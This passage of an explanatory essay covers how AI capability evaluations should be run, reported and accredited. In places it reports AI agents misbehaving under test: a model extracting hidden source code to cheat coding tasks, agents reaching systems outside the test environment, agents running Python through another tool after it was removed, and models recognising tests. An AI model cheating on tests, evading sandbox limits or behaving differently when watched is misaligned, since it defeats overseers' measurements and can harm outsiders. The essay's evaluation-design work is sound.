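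A tester could start checking the claim about novices by varying the test conditions. If the model exploits 40 planted flaws in unprotected programs but only 5 when ordinary security software is on, the tester should report that the higher score applies only to unprotected targets. This takes little extra work, and a standard could require it now.

A stronger check would compare the cheap planted-flaw test with a more realistic trial, in which novices use the model. Testers could run the planted-flaw test on many models and the novice trial on three of them. Suppose those three score 20, 40 and 60 on the planted flaws. If they raise the novices' success rate by 1, 4 and 15 percentage points, the cheap test seems to be a useful warning. If the increases are 4, 1 and 3 points, there is little reason to rely on it. Results from three models wouldn't prove much either way, and each trial needs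 hundreds of volunteers. Institutes could share the cost by running one such study for everyone who uses the benchmark.

Field testing goes further by observing how people use a system in realistic conditions. NIST's ARIA programme combines field testing with ordinary model tests and red-teaming, partly to find effects nobody predicted (GovCIO Media, *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). These approaches suit ordinary uses, such as customer service or recommending homes, but for cyber-attacks testers have to use practice networks, and for biological weapons they can only test harmless parts of the work.

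Developers could also write down what they predict from a test before release and compare it with what happens. If a developer predicts that a model won't help novices break into networks, and investigators later trace several such attacks to it, the test was a poor predictor. A lack of attacks would be weaker evidence that the test was right, because safeguards may have stopped people from using an ability the model has, and criminals rarely tell anyone which model they used.

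## What must be fixed for two evaluators to reach the same result?

Two evaluators can choose the same benchmark and still publish different scores for the same model, because each has to make dozens of smaller decisions about how to run it. These decisions make up the evaluation protocol, the full set of procedures for running and scoring a test. In 2026, one such decision changed a model's result from about 11 hours to more than 270, and another changed a different model's score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent.

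### What a protocol has to specify

The table draws mainly on the July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and temperature is a setting that controls how random its output is.

| Decision | What to specify | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and which company serves it | Two providers run the same model with different memory limits |
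| Safeguards | On or off, and any attempts to get around them | A refusal looks like a lack of ability |
| Prompts | Full wording and format | One model misreads a task that clearer wording would explain |
| Model settings | Temperature and reasoning effort | One laboratory lets the model think for longer |
| Tools and harness | Every tool, and how the agent keeps its notes | An agent forgets its own plan |
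| Budget | Tokens, time and money for each attempt | A slow model runs out before it finishes |
| Attempts | How many, and how to combine the results | One success in ten counts as a pass in one laboratory and a failure in another |
| Grading | Answer key or rubric, and any grading model | Laboratories give the same answer different grades |
| Refusals and cheating | A definition, and how to score them | Testers drop attempts that others count as failures |
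| Debugging | How to look for faults, and which attempts to repeat | A broken task looks like a weak model |

Testers can't control all of this. A model's answers vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because the provider's computers process several requests together. A provider may also change how it serves a model between two laboratories' tests. The Network suggests trying a few items first and investigating any large gap between the results and the developer's published scores. This should catch a badly configured model, though the gap may also arise because the developer used a different protocol.

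The rule for combining attempts can matter as much as the number of attempts. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe a test in which a model tried each of 79 hacking tasks ten times. On 45 of the tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A tester who requires only one success would count all 45 as passed, while one who requires ten would count none. Their scores would differ by 57 percentage points on the same records.

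### How to count cheating: GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's "50% time horizon". This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

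METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

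The estimate depends on how testers score cheating. In a smaller example, a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 60 per cent if the tester drops those attempts, leaving three successes out of five. Only the first rule gives a rate below 50 per cent, which suggests a time horizon shorter than 16 hours.

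None of the rules measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task properly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Dropping the attempts could make the model look better than it is, because it may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Dropping them also left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been very informative.

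METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other evidence, including scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

A standard could define cheating, choose one rule for the main result and require testers to report the results under the other two rules beside it. Laboratories could still get different results if they worded prompts and task instructions differently, which METR believes affects how often a model cheats. Testers could also close the loophole and run the task again, but earlier models would have taken a slightly different test.

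### How much the harness matters: GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation reports that people can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need, so a score of 60 per cent does not mean the model solved 60 per cent of the games.

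ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer designed. With it, Astra keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses its history when that grows too long to fit. The scores below, in per cent, are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

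| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9, come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. With the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be chance, because ARC Prize uses a single run instead of averaging several. A budget limit does little to make results comparable if testers can exceed it for some models. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs cost more, and the most expensive cost almost $50,000.

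OpenAI had already criticised the Standard harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. In long games, the model also could no longer see its earliest moves. When OpenAI turned on two memory settings it uses in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has a commercial interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support its explanation.

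Some news reports then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the non-public games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent, so Astra's 99.9 per cent reflects a better memory as well as a better model.

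### The same conditions or the best performance?

Comparing models requires testing them under the same conditions, but finding out what a determined attacker could do with a model requires getting its best performance, which may take different prompts, tools and settings for each model. Testers call this work elicitation. The conflict is the same as with the choice of harness, but it covers every setting. If a standard fixed none of them, a tester could spend a month on one model and an afternoon on another.

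The Network treats grading and generation separately. Graders should always use the same criteria, so that differences in scores come from the models' answers. How strictly to fix the prompts and settings that produce those answers depends on the purpose of the test. In the earlier example with 100 planted flaws, every laboratory would use the same script to decide whether a break-in worked. A laboratory trying to find the most a model can do could still write separate instructions for each model.

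Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If a model has a 40 per cent chance of solving each of 100 tasks, whatever the prompt, a tester who tries 20 prompts and reports only the best result will get about 49 per cent on average, by luck.

The Network therefore advises evaluators to divide the test items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. With 100 flaws, that might mean 3, 75 and 22. A score based on 22 tasks has a wide margin of error, but the Network calls these shares a rule of thumb, and a larger benchmark could reserve more tasks for the final score.

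An experiment with ARC-AGI-3 shows why the final tasks need to be new. With a harness built by hand for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. Much of the high score came from the work of the people who built the harness. The memory features in the Provider Adapter are a fairer form of help because they are more general.

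A standard could require both a fixed run and a best-effort run. ARC Prize now does something similar, publishing labelled results from both harnesses. The standard would specify the harness, prompts and budget for the fixed run. For the best-effort run, it would have to limit the tester's effort, for example to ten working days and a set amount of computing, because a tester can always try another prompt. The developer could suggest settings, but the tester should try others too, since an attacker may not follow the developer's advice. Even then, the result would only be the best that this tester found.

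The main objection is cost, since Astra's best run with each harness cost about $45,000 in total. An evaluator with less money could do the fixed run first and add the best-effort run only if the score came near a level of concern. But a fixed run is most misleading for the models that its harness suits least. GPT-5.6 Sol's score almost tripled with two settings, so an evaluator would need to start the best-effort run well before the fixed-run score looked alarming.

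### What the institutes learned by testing together

The Network's joint exercises are the best evidence of what happens when several institutes work on the same test. The first, in November 2024, tested Llama 3.1 405B. Small differences in method and the techniques testers used to improve the model's performance could both change the results, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*.

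The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The participants used only one language model as a grader, and feedback afterwards pointed out the risk that its verdicts would influence the human graders. For the next exercise, Seah and colleagues used two grading models and kept their verdicts on a separate sheet.

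The third exercise covered AI agents and had the same nine participants. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents, A and B, each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as creating a fake identity. Others were ordinary requests with a hidden risk, such as posting a file of messages, one of which contained a password.

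People and grading models often disagreed about whether an agent had behaved safely. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, gives average disagreement rates of about 23 per cent for one grading model and 28 per cent for the other. In some cases an agent started on a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question. People failed it for going along with the request, while some grading models passed it because it hadn't completed the task.

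People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test. Their scoring rules also mixed safety with ability. On some harmless tasks, an agent that couldn't operate a tool failed the safety test, even if it had done nothing dangerous.

Britain led the other half, on cybersecurity. British, European and Australian testers ran two open models, called E and F, on 40 professional-level hacking tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 tasks from Intercode, which turned out to be much easier. The baseline was ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a temperature of 0.7. The institutes then varied these and other settings to see which affected the score.

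Most changes had little effect. Doubling the token limit brought almost no extra successes, and asking the models to reason step by step didn't help. The uncertainty in the scores fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Higher temperatures worsened one model's performance, but that model is E in the detailed analysis and F in the summary, so a laboratory would have to check the data before building on this finding.

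The exercise covered only two models, and others may respond differently. Seah and colleagues note that a stronger model might make use of a longer budget. They recommend trying settings on a few tasks before the full test and choosing a token limit high enough that more tokens would not help.

Faults in the test could matter more than these settings. The instructions for one task named a file that didn't exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search for error messages found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13 per cent of model E's. In one set of baseline runs, model E scored about 68 per cent on Intercode and model F about 57. Dropping every failed attempt with a sign of a fault would raise scores like these to about 70 and 68 per cent, removing most of the gap.

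That correction would be too generous to model F, since the tasks could usually still be solved another way. But a tester who makes such choices after seeing the scores can favour either model, so the protocol should specify in advance what counts as a fault and when to repeat an attempt.

Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up with a smaller joint test of how agents leak data during routine work, when nobody is attacking them. They chose the subject partly because the third exercise had shown that agents struggle to handle sensitive data even without an attack.

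### Repeatability and reproducibility

In metrology, the science of measurement, repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a measurement with the same method, staff and equipment within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories, with their own staff and equipment, measure the same thing.

Metrologists estimate both with interlaboratory trials. An organiser sends identical samples to several laboratories, and each measures its sample several times using the same written method. The international standard ISO 5725 explains how to analyse the results.

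The same calculation would work for a hacking test. In a hypothetical trial, three institutes each run the test ten times on the same model, and their average scores are 35, 40 and 45 per cent. Within each institute, the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, or a variance of 9. The variance of the three averages is 25. Because each average covers ten runs, variation between runs accounts for 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9, of that variance, and differences between the institutes account for the other 24.1. The total variance for a single run at any institute is 24.1 + 9, or 33.1, which gives a standard deviation of about 5.8 points.

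In 95 per cent of cases, two results should differ by no more than about 2.8 times the standard deviation. That limit is about 8 points for two runs at one institute and 16 points for runs at two different institutes. An institute that only repeated its own test would therefore badly underestimate how far another institute's result might be from its own.

The third joint exercise provides figures for repeatability. Across repeated attempts, the standard deviation of the scores ranged from about 2 points on Cybench to 5.5 on Intercode, depending on the model and prompt. At 5.5 points, two runs by the same team could differ by 15. The exercise shows much less about reproducibility, because the institutes divided the settings between them. A proper interlaboratory trial would require every institute to run the same protocol on the same model without conferring until the end.

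When several institutes test the same model to compare their results, a downloadable model like Llama 3.1 405B is an almost perfect sample because, unlike chemical samples, its copies are identical and don't degrade. For a closed model, the developer would have to keep serving one frozen version in the same way until every institute had finished.

AI testers also lack a reference sample with a known value, which chemists often have. Nobody knows any model's true hacking ability. Institutes could still check their grading by all grading the same set of recorded answers, using answers whose grades a panel of experts had already agreed on. If their grades matched but their full test results didn't, the difference would have to come from how they ran the model.

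Close agreement wouldn't prove that a result is right. If every institute used the task with the wrong file name, they could all report the same score, which would be too low.

### Keeping the agent inside the test

A protocol also has to specify what an agent can reach during a test. In 2026, agents under evaluation reached computer systems outside the test environment. This can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. It also affects the measurement, since an agent with outside access may find help or answers that agents in other laboratories did not have.

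So far, the proposed requirements are fairly general. The Network's guide advises evaluators to isolate the test environment, turn off internet access unless the task needs it, and use language models to search the records for cheating. CAISI's voluntary practices from October also cover incidents where agents bypass their controls.

A standard for agent tests would need to be more specific. It could require evaluators to enforce limits through the computer system, not only through the agent's instructions or its list of tools. In the third joint exercise, testers removed the tool for running Python code but left Python on the machine, and the agents ran it through another tool. This was harmless, but it shows that an agent can keep an ability after testers remove the tool meant to provide it.

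Isolating the test environment can make a task impossible, though. One Intercode task needed a file from the internet, which the environment couldn't reach, and both models failed it in all ten attempts. Evaluators who cut off the internet should first copy in everything the tasks need, then check that each task can still be solved.

Simulated tools can make a test less realistic. In the fraud and data-leak tests, Seah and colleagues replaced real tools with simulations so that agents couldn't affect anyone outside. In English alone, agents noticed this in at least two cases with one model and five with the other. An agent that thinks nothing is real may be more willing to do harm. Better simulations would reduce this problem and be safer than giving the agent real accounts.

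Evaluators also need a plan for when isolation fails. A standard could require them to watch the network from outside the test environment, name someone who can stop the run at once, and agree beforehand whom to warn. ARC Prize let Astra write and run code in an isolated environment and reported no evidence that the model had tried to break out. Such a statement would be more useful if the evaluator also had to explain what it had monitored.

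## What should be reported, and who checks the evaluators?

A protocol is of little use to outsiders if the evaluator's report doesn't describe it. Developers publish many of their safety test results in model reports, also called system cards, when they release a model. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), these reports often omit basic details of how the developer ran a test. When testing o3, for example, OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions in a public benchmark about laboratory protocols into open-ended ones. OpenAI said this made the test harder and more realistic, but it also meant that readers could not directly compare o3's score with scores on the original questions.

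Readers have to trust the evaluator even when a report is complete, so they also need reason to believe that the evaluator was competent and free to publish unfavorable results.

### What a reader needs to know

The third part of NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft on automated tests, covers analysis and reporting. In it, CAISI asks evaluators to report the uncertainty of their scores and to qualify their claims, according to ExecutiveGov. In *What information should AI evaluators share?* Canada's industry department (ISED) gives a similar minimum: the test's purpose, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest.

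STREAM is much more detailed, with 28 criteria. Despite its full name, A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, it is not a formal standard. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They designed it for benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, but think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. The table applies STREAM to the earlier test, in which a model exploited 40 of 100 planted security flaws.

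| Part of STREAM | What the report should include | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The threat in question, the scores that would settle it, and a sample task with an answer | Whether 40 is a reason for concern |
| Construction and grading (9) | Number and type of tasks, who wrote the answer key, and how well graders agreed | Whether the developer picked these 100 tasks from a set of 500 |
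| Elicitation (3) | Model version, active safeguards, and efforts to get the best performance | Whether the public will get the same model |
| Performance (3) | Average and best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions | Whether another run might give 30 or 50 |
| Baseline (5) | How people did and who they were, or why there is no human comparison | Whether professionals score 10 or 90 |
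| Interpretation (5) | Conclusions, what would have disproved them, predictions, disagreements, and time allowed before release | Whether anyone could still have acted on the result |

One of the more demanding criteria concerns what a score would prove. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a multiple-choice test on which human novices score 60 per cent. Before the test, the developer and an outside body agree that a model scoring below 60 per cent probably lacks expert skills, and that a higher score means more testing. If the developer could choose the cut-off afterwards, it could always set one just above the model's score. The two should also agree beforehand how to treat a score whose margin of error crosses the cut-off.

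STREAM gives a report one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Some criteria apply only to certain tests. A multiple-choice test needs no description of its graders, so a report on one with a human baseline has 20 criteria to meet. Such a report could omit the model version and still score 19 out of 20, although nobody could tell whether the result applied to the released model. Making a few criteria compulsory would be safer than adding up points.

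STREAM also assesses only the report, so a developer can get full marks for a bad test if the report gives readers enough information to see that the test is bad.

The list omits one useful item, the result on each task. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89, so a rival with 87 may be no better. Results for each task can settle some of these cases. Suppose one model solves 80 tasks and another solves 87. Judging from the totals alone, the difference could easily be chance. But if the second model solved the same 80 tasks plus 7 more, the difference would be statistically significant, because the second model did better on all seven tasks where the results differed. Evaluators could publish these results by task number without revealing the tasks.

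### Applying the list to a 2026 report

Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) explains how the company tested the model on ordinary benchmarks. The criteria on threats don't apply because these benchmarks don't test dangerous abilities, but most of the other criteria do apply.

One entry covers SWE-Bench Pro, the programming benchmark in which OpenAI found about 30 per cent of the tasks broken. According to the entry, Google ran its own models, averaged five runs and followed the benchmark's official method, which specifies the scoring. The entry names the harness as an internal version of Google's Antigravity software but doesn't describe it. A harness can change a score by tens of points, so another laboratory couldn't repeat the test from this entry. It also gives no margin of error.

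The entry on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark for agents, is better in this respect because Google reports results only for the benchmark's default harness. It took other companies' scores from the public leaderboard. For three competing models, Google used results at the highest reasoning setting where it could find them and otherwise the best available. A competing model's score might therefore be lower than the model could achieve, and readers would notice this only if the setting were listed beside each score.

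Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the exact model ID, the reasoning level and the sampling settings, which covers much of the elicitation detail STREAM calls for. For smaller benchmarks Google averaged "multiple trials", but its general statement on method does not give the number of trials.

A shared template would make such gaps easier to spot, and CAISI has published one for evaluation reports. In July 2026 NIST also released the first public draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). It is a "zero draft", NIST's term for a text it writes to offer to a standards body. A reporting template could become a formal standard sooner than most test methods, since laboratories can agree on what to report while they still disagree about how to test.

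### Why evaluators keep some details secret

Apart from the risk of contamination, publishing some test questions is dangerous because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon may include correct instructions for making one. Publishing working attacks on a model's safeguards is also dangerous.

Evaluators can often remove only the dangerous details from what they report. In a sample entry by McCaslin and colleagues, the evaluator blacks out the name of a virus and the laboratory steps. Readers can still see what kind of answer the question requires and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test.

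To limit contamination, ISED recommends publishing only some of the questions. Suppose an evaluator publishes 200 of 1,000 questions, chosen at random, and keeps the rest private. A model scores 85 per cent on the public questions and 70 per cent on the private ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 6 points, so the model has probably trained on the public questions or very similar ones. ISED warns that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators may have to withhold a large share, though they have not agreed on how large.

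### Sequestered tests: NIST's AITE programme

NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) keeps whole datasets private. According to the road map of 24 July (NIST, 2026), data providers give NIST a dataset that others can't access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit their models, and NIST tests them all on the same data with the same scoring. It then posts each model's score, with its uncertainty, on a public leaderboard.

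The programme started with three tests and results from one model. The tests cover quantum dots, genomics data and video events, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*. None covers hacking or weapons. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of datasets, including sensitive government data, but has set no dates. It also warns that scores on the current tasks may not carry over to new ones.

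Because the data is secret, outsiders can't check the questions for faults. OpenAI's engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading the problems and their hidden tests. In AITE, only NIST and the data provider could do that. Outsiders also have to trust that the data provider has not shown the questions to a developer. NIST could reduce the first problem by asking independent experts to audit each dataset under a confidentiality agreement and publishing the number of faults they find.

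### Tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets

In most private tests, either the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's computers or the developer hands over its model, so one side risks exposing something secret. A secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer's hardware, can keep both the questions and the model secret. It also produces a signed record of the software it is running, which each side can check in a step called attestation.

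OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for such tests, tried one in 2024 with the British institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how it worked:

1. Each side provided a fake version of its secret material, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real thing.
2. Both sides read the code and approved it.
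3. They sent the real model and questions to the enclave in encrypted form.
4. The enclave ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds for the transfer and computing. No real secrets were at risk, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions.

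CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) mentions measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity as one possible use and says the research will inform voluntary standards.

The first double-blind test of a company's proprietary model took place in August 2026. Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The institute used its own unpublished prompts, and AVERI used some from the industry group MLCommons, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

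*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the model "frontier class". The label is generous because Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and Google had already published its evaluation of the newer 3.1 version in March. The pilot shows that two organisations can protect real secrets in this way, but testing the largest models would be harder. Trask and colleagues warn that when a model runs on many chips, the timing of signals between the chips could reveal information about the model. An agent test would also have to fit its tools and practice network inside the enclave.

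The public can verify less than the participants can. Attestation identifies the software in the enclave, but outsiders also need to know that the model inside is the one customers use. The developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, but someone would still have to check it against the model on the company's commercial servers. Nobody outside the evaluator's team can read the questions and answers, so a grading error could go unnoticed. Everyone also has to trust the hardware, and earlier enclaves had security flaws.

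### Telling different people different things

ISED recommends matching the level of detail to the audience. The public should get enough information to understand the result without learning how to misuse the model. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need a detailed account of each weakness to fix it.

Under STREAM, a developer that withholds a dangerous detail loses no points if it shares the detail with an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and that body provides a statement for the model report.

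Readers then have to trust that body's statement. The statement would be more useful if it listed which records the body checked, how long the body had and what the developer didn't show it. The body must also be free to publish such a statement. As long as the American administration stops its own evaluators from publishing assessments, a developer could share everything with them and the public might still learn nothing.

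Relying on a few trusted bodies also reduces outside criticism. Several developers already share many details with institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), but more detailed public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. A sensible practice would therefore be to withhold only specific details, explain why, and publish the rest.

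### What access do outside evaluators need?

An evaluator can answer some questions with an ordinary customer account but needs much more for others.

| Question | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Can ordinary users get harmful help? | The public product |
| What could an attacker do after getting past the safeguards? | A version with the safeguards off |
| Did the model cheat or notice the test? | Its written reasoning and a record of its actions |
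| Had it seen the questions in training? | A way to search the training data |
| Did the developer report all its tests? | Internal records and interviews with staff |

The last row describes an audit, which checks whether the developer's own claims are true. An auditor might find, for example, that a developer ran a test six times and published the two best results, something that no outside test of the finished model would reveal.

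Many outside evaluators have only black-box access, meaning they can send the model questions and read its answers. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports that getting more access usually involves long legal agreements, visits to a secure site or limits on what evaluators may ask. It proposes making outside scrutiny routine, with simpler procedures and shared software that protects secrets. In one demonstration, OpenMined and the research group EleutherAI let evaluators query a private training dataset without seeing the sensitive data in it (OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*). An evaluator could use such a system to search the training data for test questions.

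Developers have good reason to be careful, because a stolen model could do more harm than a missed test. But evaluators also have secrets, including their test questions, and existing arrangements protect these particularly poorly, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025).

### Evaluators who depend on the developer

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts that had tested its models, including Gemini 3. Publishing the names helps, but readers also need to know who paid for the work, who chose the tests, and whether the evaluators could publish findings without the developer's permission. ISED wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can judge whether a result needs further independent testing.

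An evaluator that a developer pays has a reason to be lenient, because the developer can hire someone else next time. An unpaid evaluator can face the same pressure if it depends on the developer for access. A non-profit that publishes a damaging report may have to wait longer for the next model, and even the government institutes have mostly depended on developers' goodwill for access. Disclosure makes readers aware of this pressure but doesn't remove it.

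Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and someone else could choose the evaluator for each model. The contract could give the evaluator a right to publish after a fixed period, say 30 days, during which the developer could fix serious weaknesses. It could also stop the developer from withdrawing access because of a bad result. Someone would have to run the fund, though, and developers would object to giving an evaluator they didn't choose access to their most sensitive models. The fund might have to let developers reject an evaluator on security grounds, with an independent body deciding whether those grounds were genuine.

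An audit required by law would have the same weakness if the developer still chose and paid the auditor.

### What laboratory accreditation would require

An independent evaluator may still be bad at the job. In other fields, accreditation is the usual way to check competence. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, sends experts to assess a laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Accreditation covers particular tests, so a laboratory may be accredited for measuring lead in water but not for counting bacteria.

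The laboratory has to define the skills each job requires and show that its staff have them. For the test with planted flaws, it would need someone who can tell from the records whether an attempt failed because of the model or a broken task. For a test on growing viruses, it would need a virologist.

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory also has to identify and deal with anything that could bias its results, including financial pressure. But the standard does not require it to be independent of the company whose products it tests. A developer's own testing team could in principle qualify, so readers would still have to ask who owns the laboratory and who pays it.

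A laboratory must use methods that suit their purpose and work out the uncertainty of its measurements. Its results should also be traceable, meaning connected to a recognised reference by an unbroken chain of comparisons. The chain for a shop's scales, for example, ends at the definition of the kilogram. Hacking ability has no such unit, but when a physical unit isn't available, the standard accepts an agreed reference method that laboratories have compared. AI evaluators could use a frozen open model and a fixed protocol, which would connect their results to one another but not to any true level of ability.

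Under the standard, laboratories should also compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can. One way is a proficiency test, an interlaboratory trial that checks the laboratories instead of the method. The organiser keeps the expected result secret. Suppose the sample is a frozen model with an agreed score of 40 per cent, and the expected standard deviation between single runs at different laboratories is 5.8 points, as in the earlier example with three institutes. A result of 45 is well within the normal range, but a result of 55 is 2.6 standard deviations away. Organisers commonly treat more than two standard deviations as a warning and more than three as a failure, so the laboratory that reported 55 would have to look for the cause. These tests would be fairly cheap to organise, because copying an open model costs almost nothing.

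### Would accreditation make poor tests look good?

Critics can reasonably reply that accrediting AI evaluators now would endorse immature tests. In 2025, a laboratory with skilled staff, complete records and no conflicts of interest could have run SWE-bench Verified perfectly and still produced misleading scores, because about one task in six was faulty. Accreditation could also slow improvement if laboratories needed new approval whenever they changed their methods, and the cost could keep small evaluators out of the market.

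ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to show that its method is suitable, which offers some protection. But the assessors have to know enough to recognise a bad method, and even the experts who checked SWE-bench Verified before its release missed its faults. For tests of propensity or of dangerous biology, specialists have no agreed method, so the critics are probably right.

Their argument is weaker for the parts of accreditation that don't depend on the method, such as staff skills, record-keeping and conflicts of interest. An accreditation body could check these now and limit its approval to automated tests with fixed answers, naming the exact version of each benchmark. Laboratories could also begin proficiency rounds before anyone offers accreditation, and the results would show whether their scores agree closely enough for accreditation to be worthwhile.

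Accredited laboratories running agreed tests would still need competition from evaluators who choose their own tests. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel cars as a warning about misleading safety evidence. The cars' software recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, and the fraud came to light after researchers measured emissions on the road. An AI model may also recognise a standard test, so developers should give some evaluators access without requiring them to reveal their tests first.

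## Who decides what test result is acceptable, and which laws need an answer?

An accredited laboratory could follow an agreed protocol exactly and report that a model solved 47 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, but the developer still wouldn't know whether to release it. Someone first has to choose an acceptance threshold, the test result at which a developer or an authority must act, for example by adding safeguards or withholding release.

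A test method produces a number, but a threshold depends on how much risk people are prepared to tolerate. Suppose researchers estimate that releasing a model that scores 50 per cent would lead to 20 extra break-ins to hospital networks a year. The model would also help hospital staff find and repair flaws in those networks. Better measurement might show that the figure is closer to 15 or 25, but people would still have to decide whether the help is worth the break-ins.

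### How developers set thresholds now

Developers mostly choose their own thresholds, which they tend to write as descriptions of what a model can do. Their own staff decide whether the evidence fits the description.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model reached Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The rating did not prevent a limited release, which began two days later and in which only a small group of testers was to get the full cyber capabilities.

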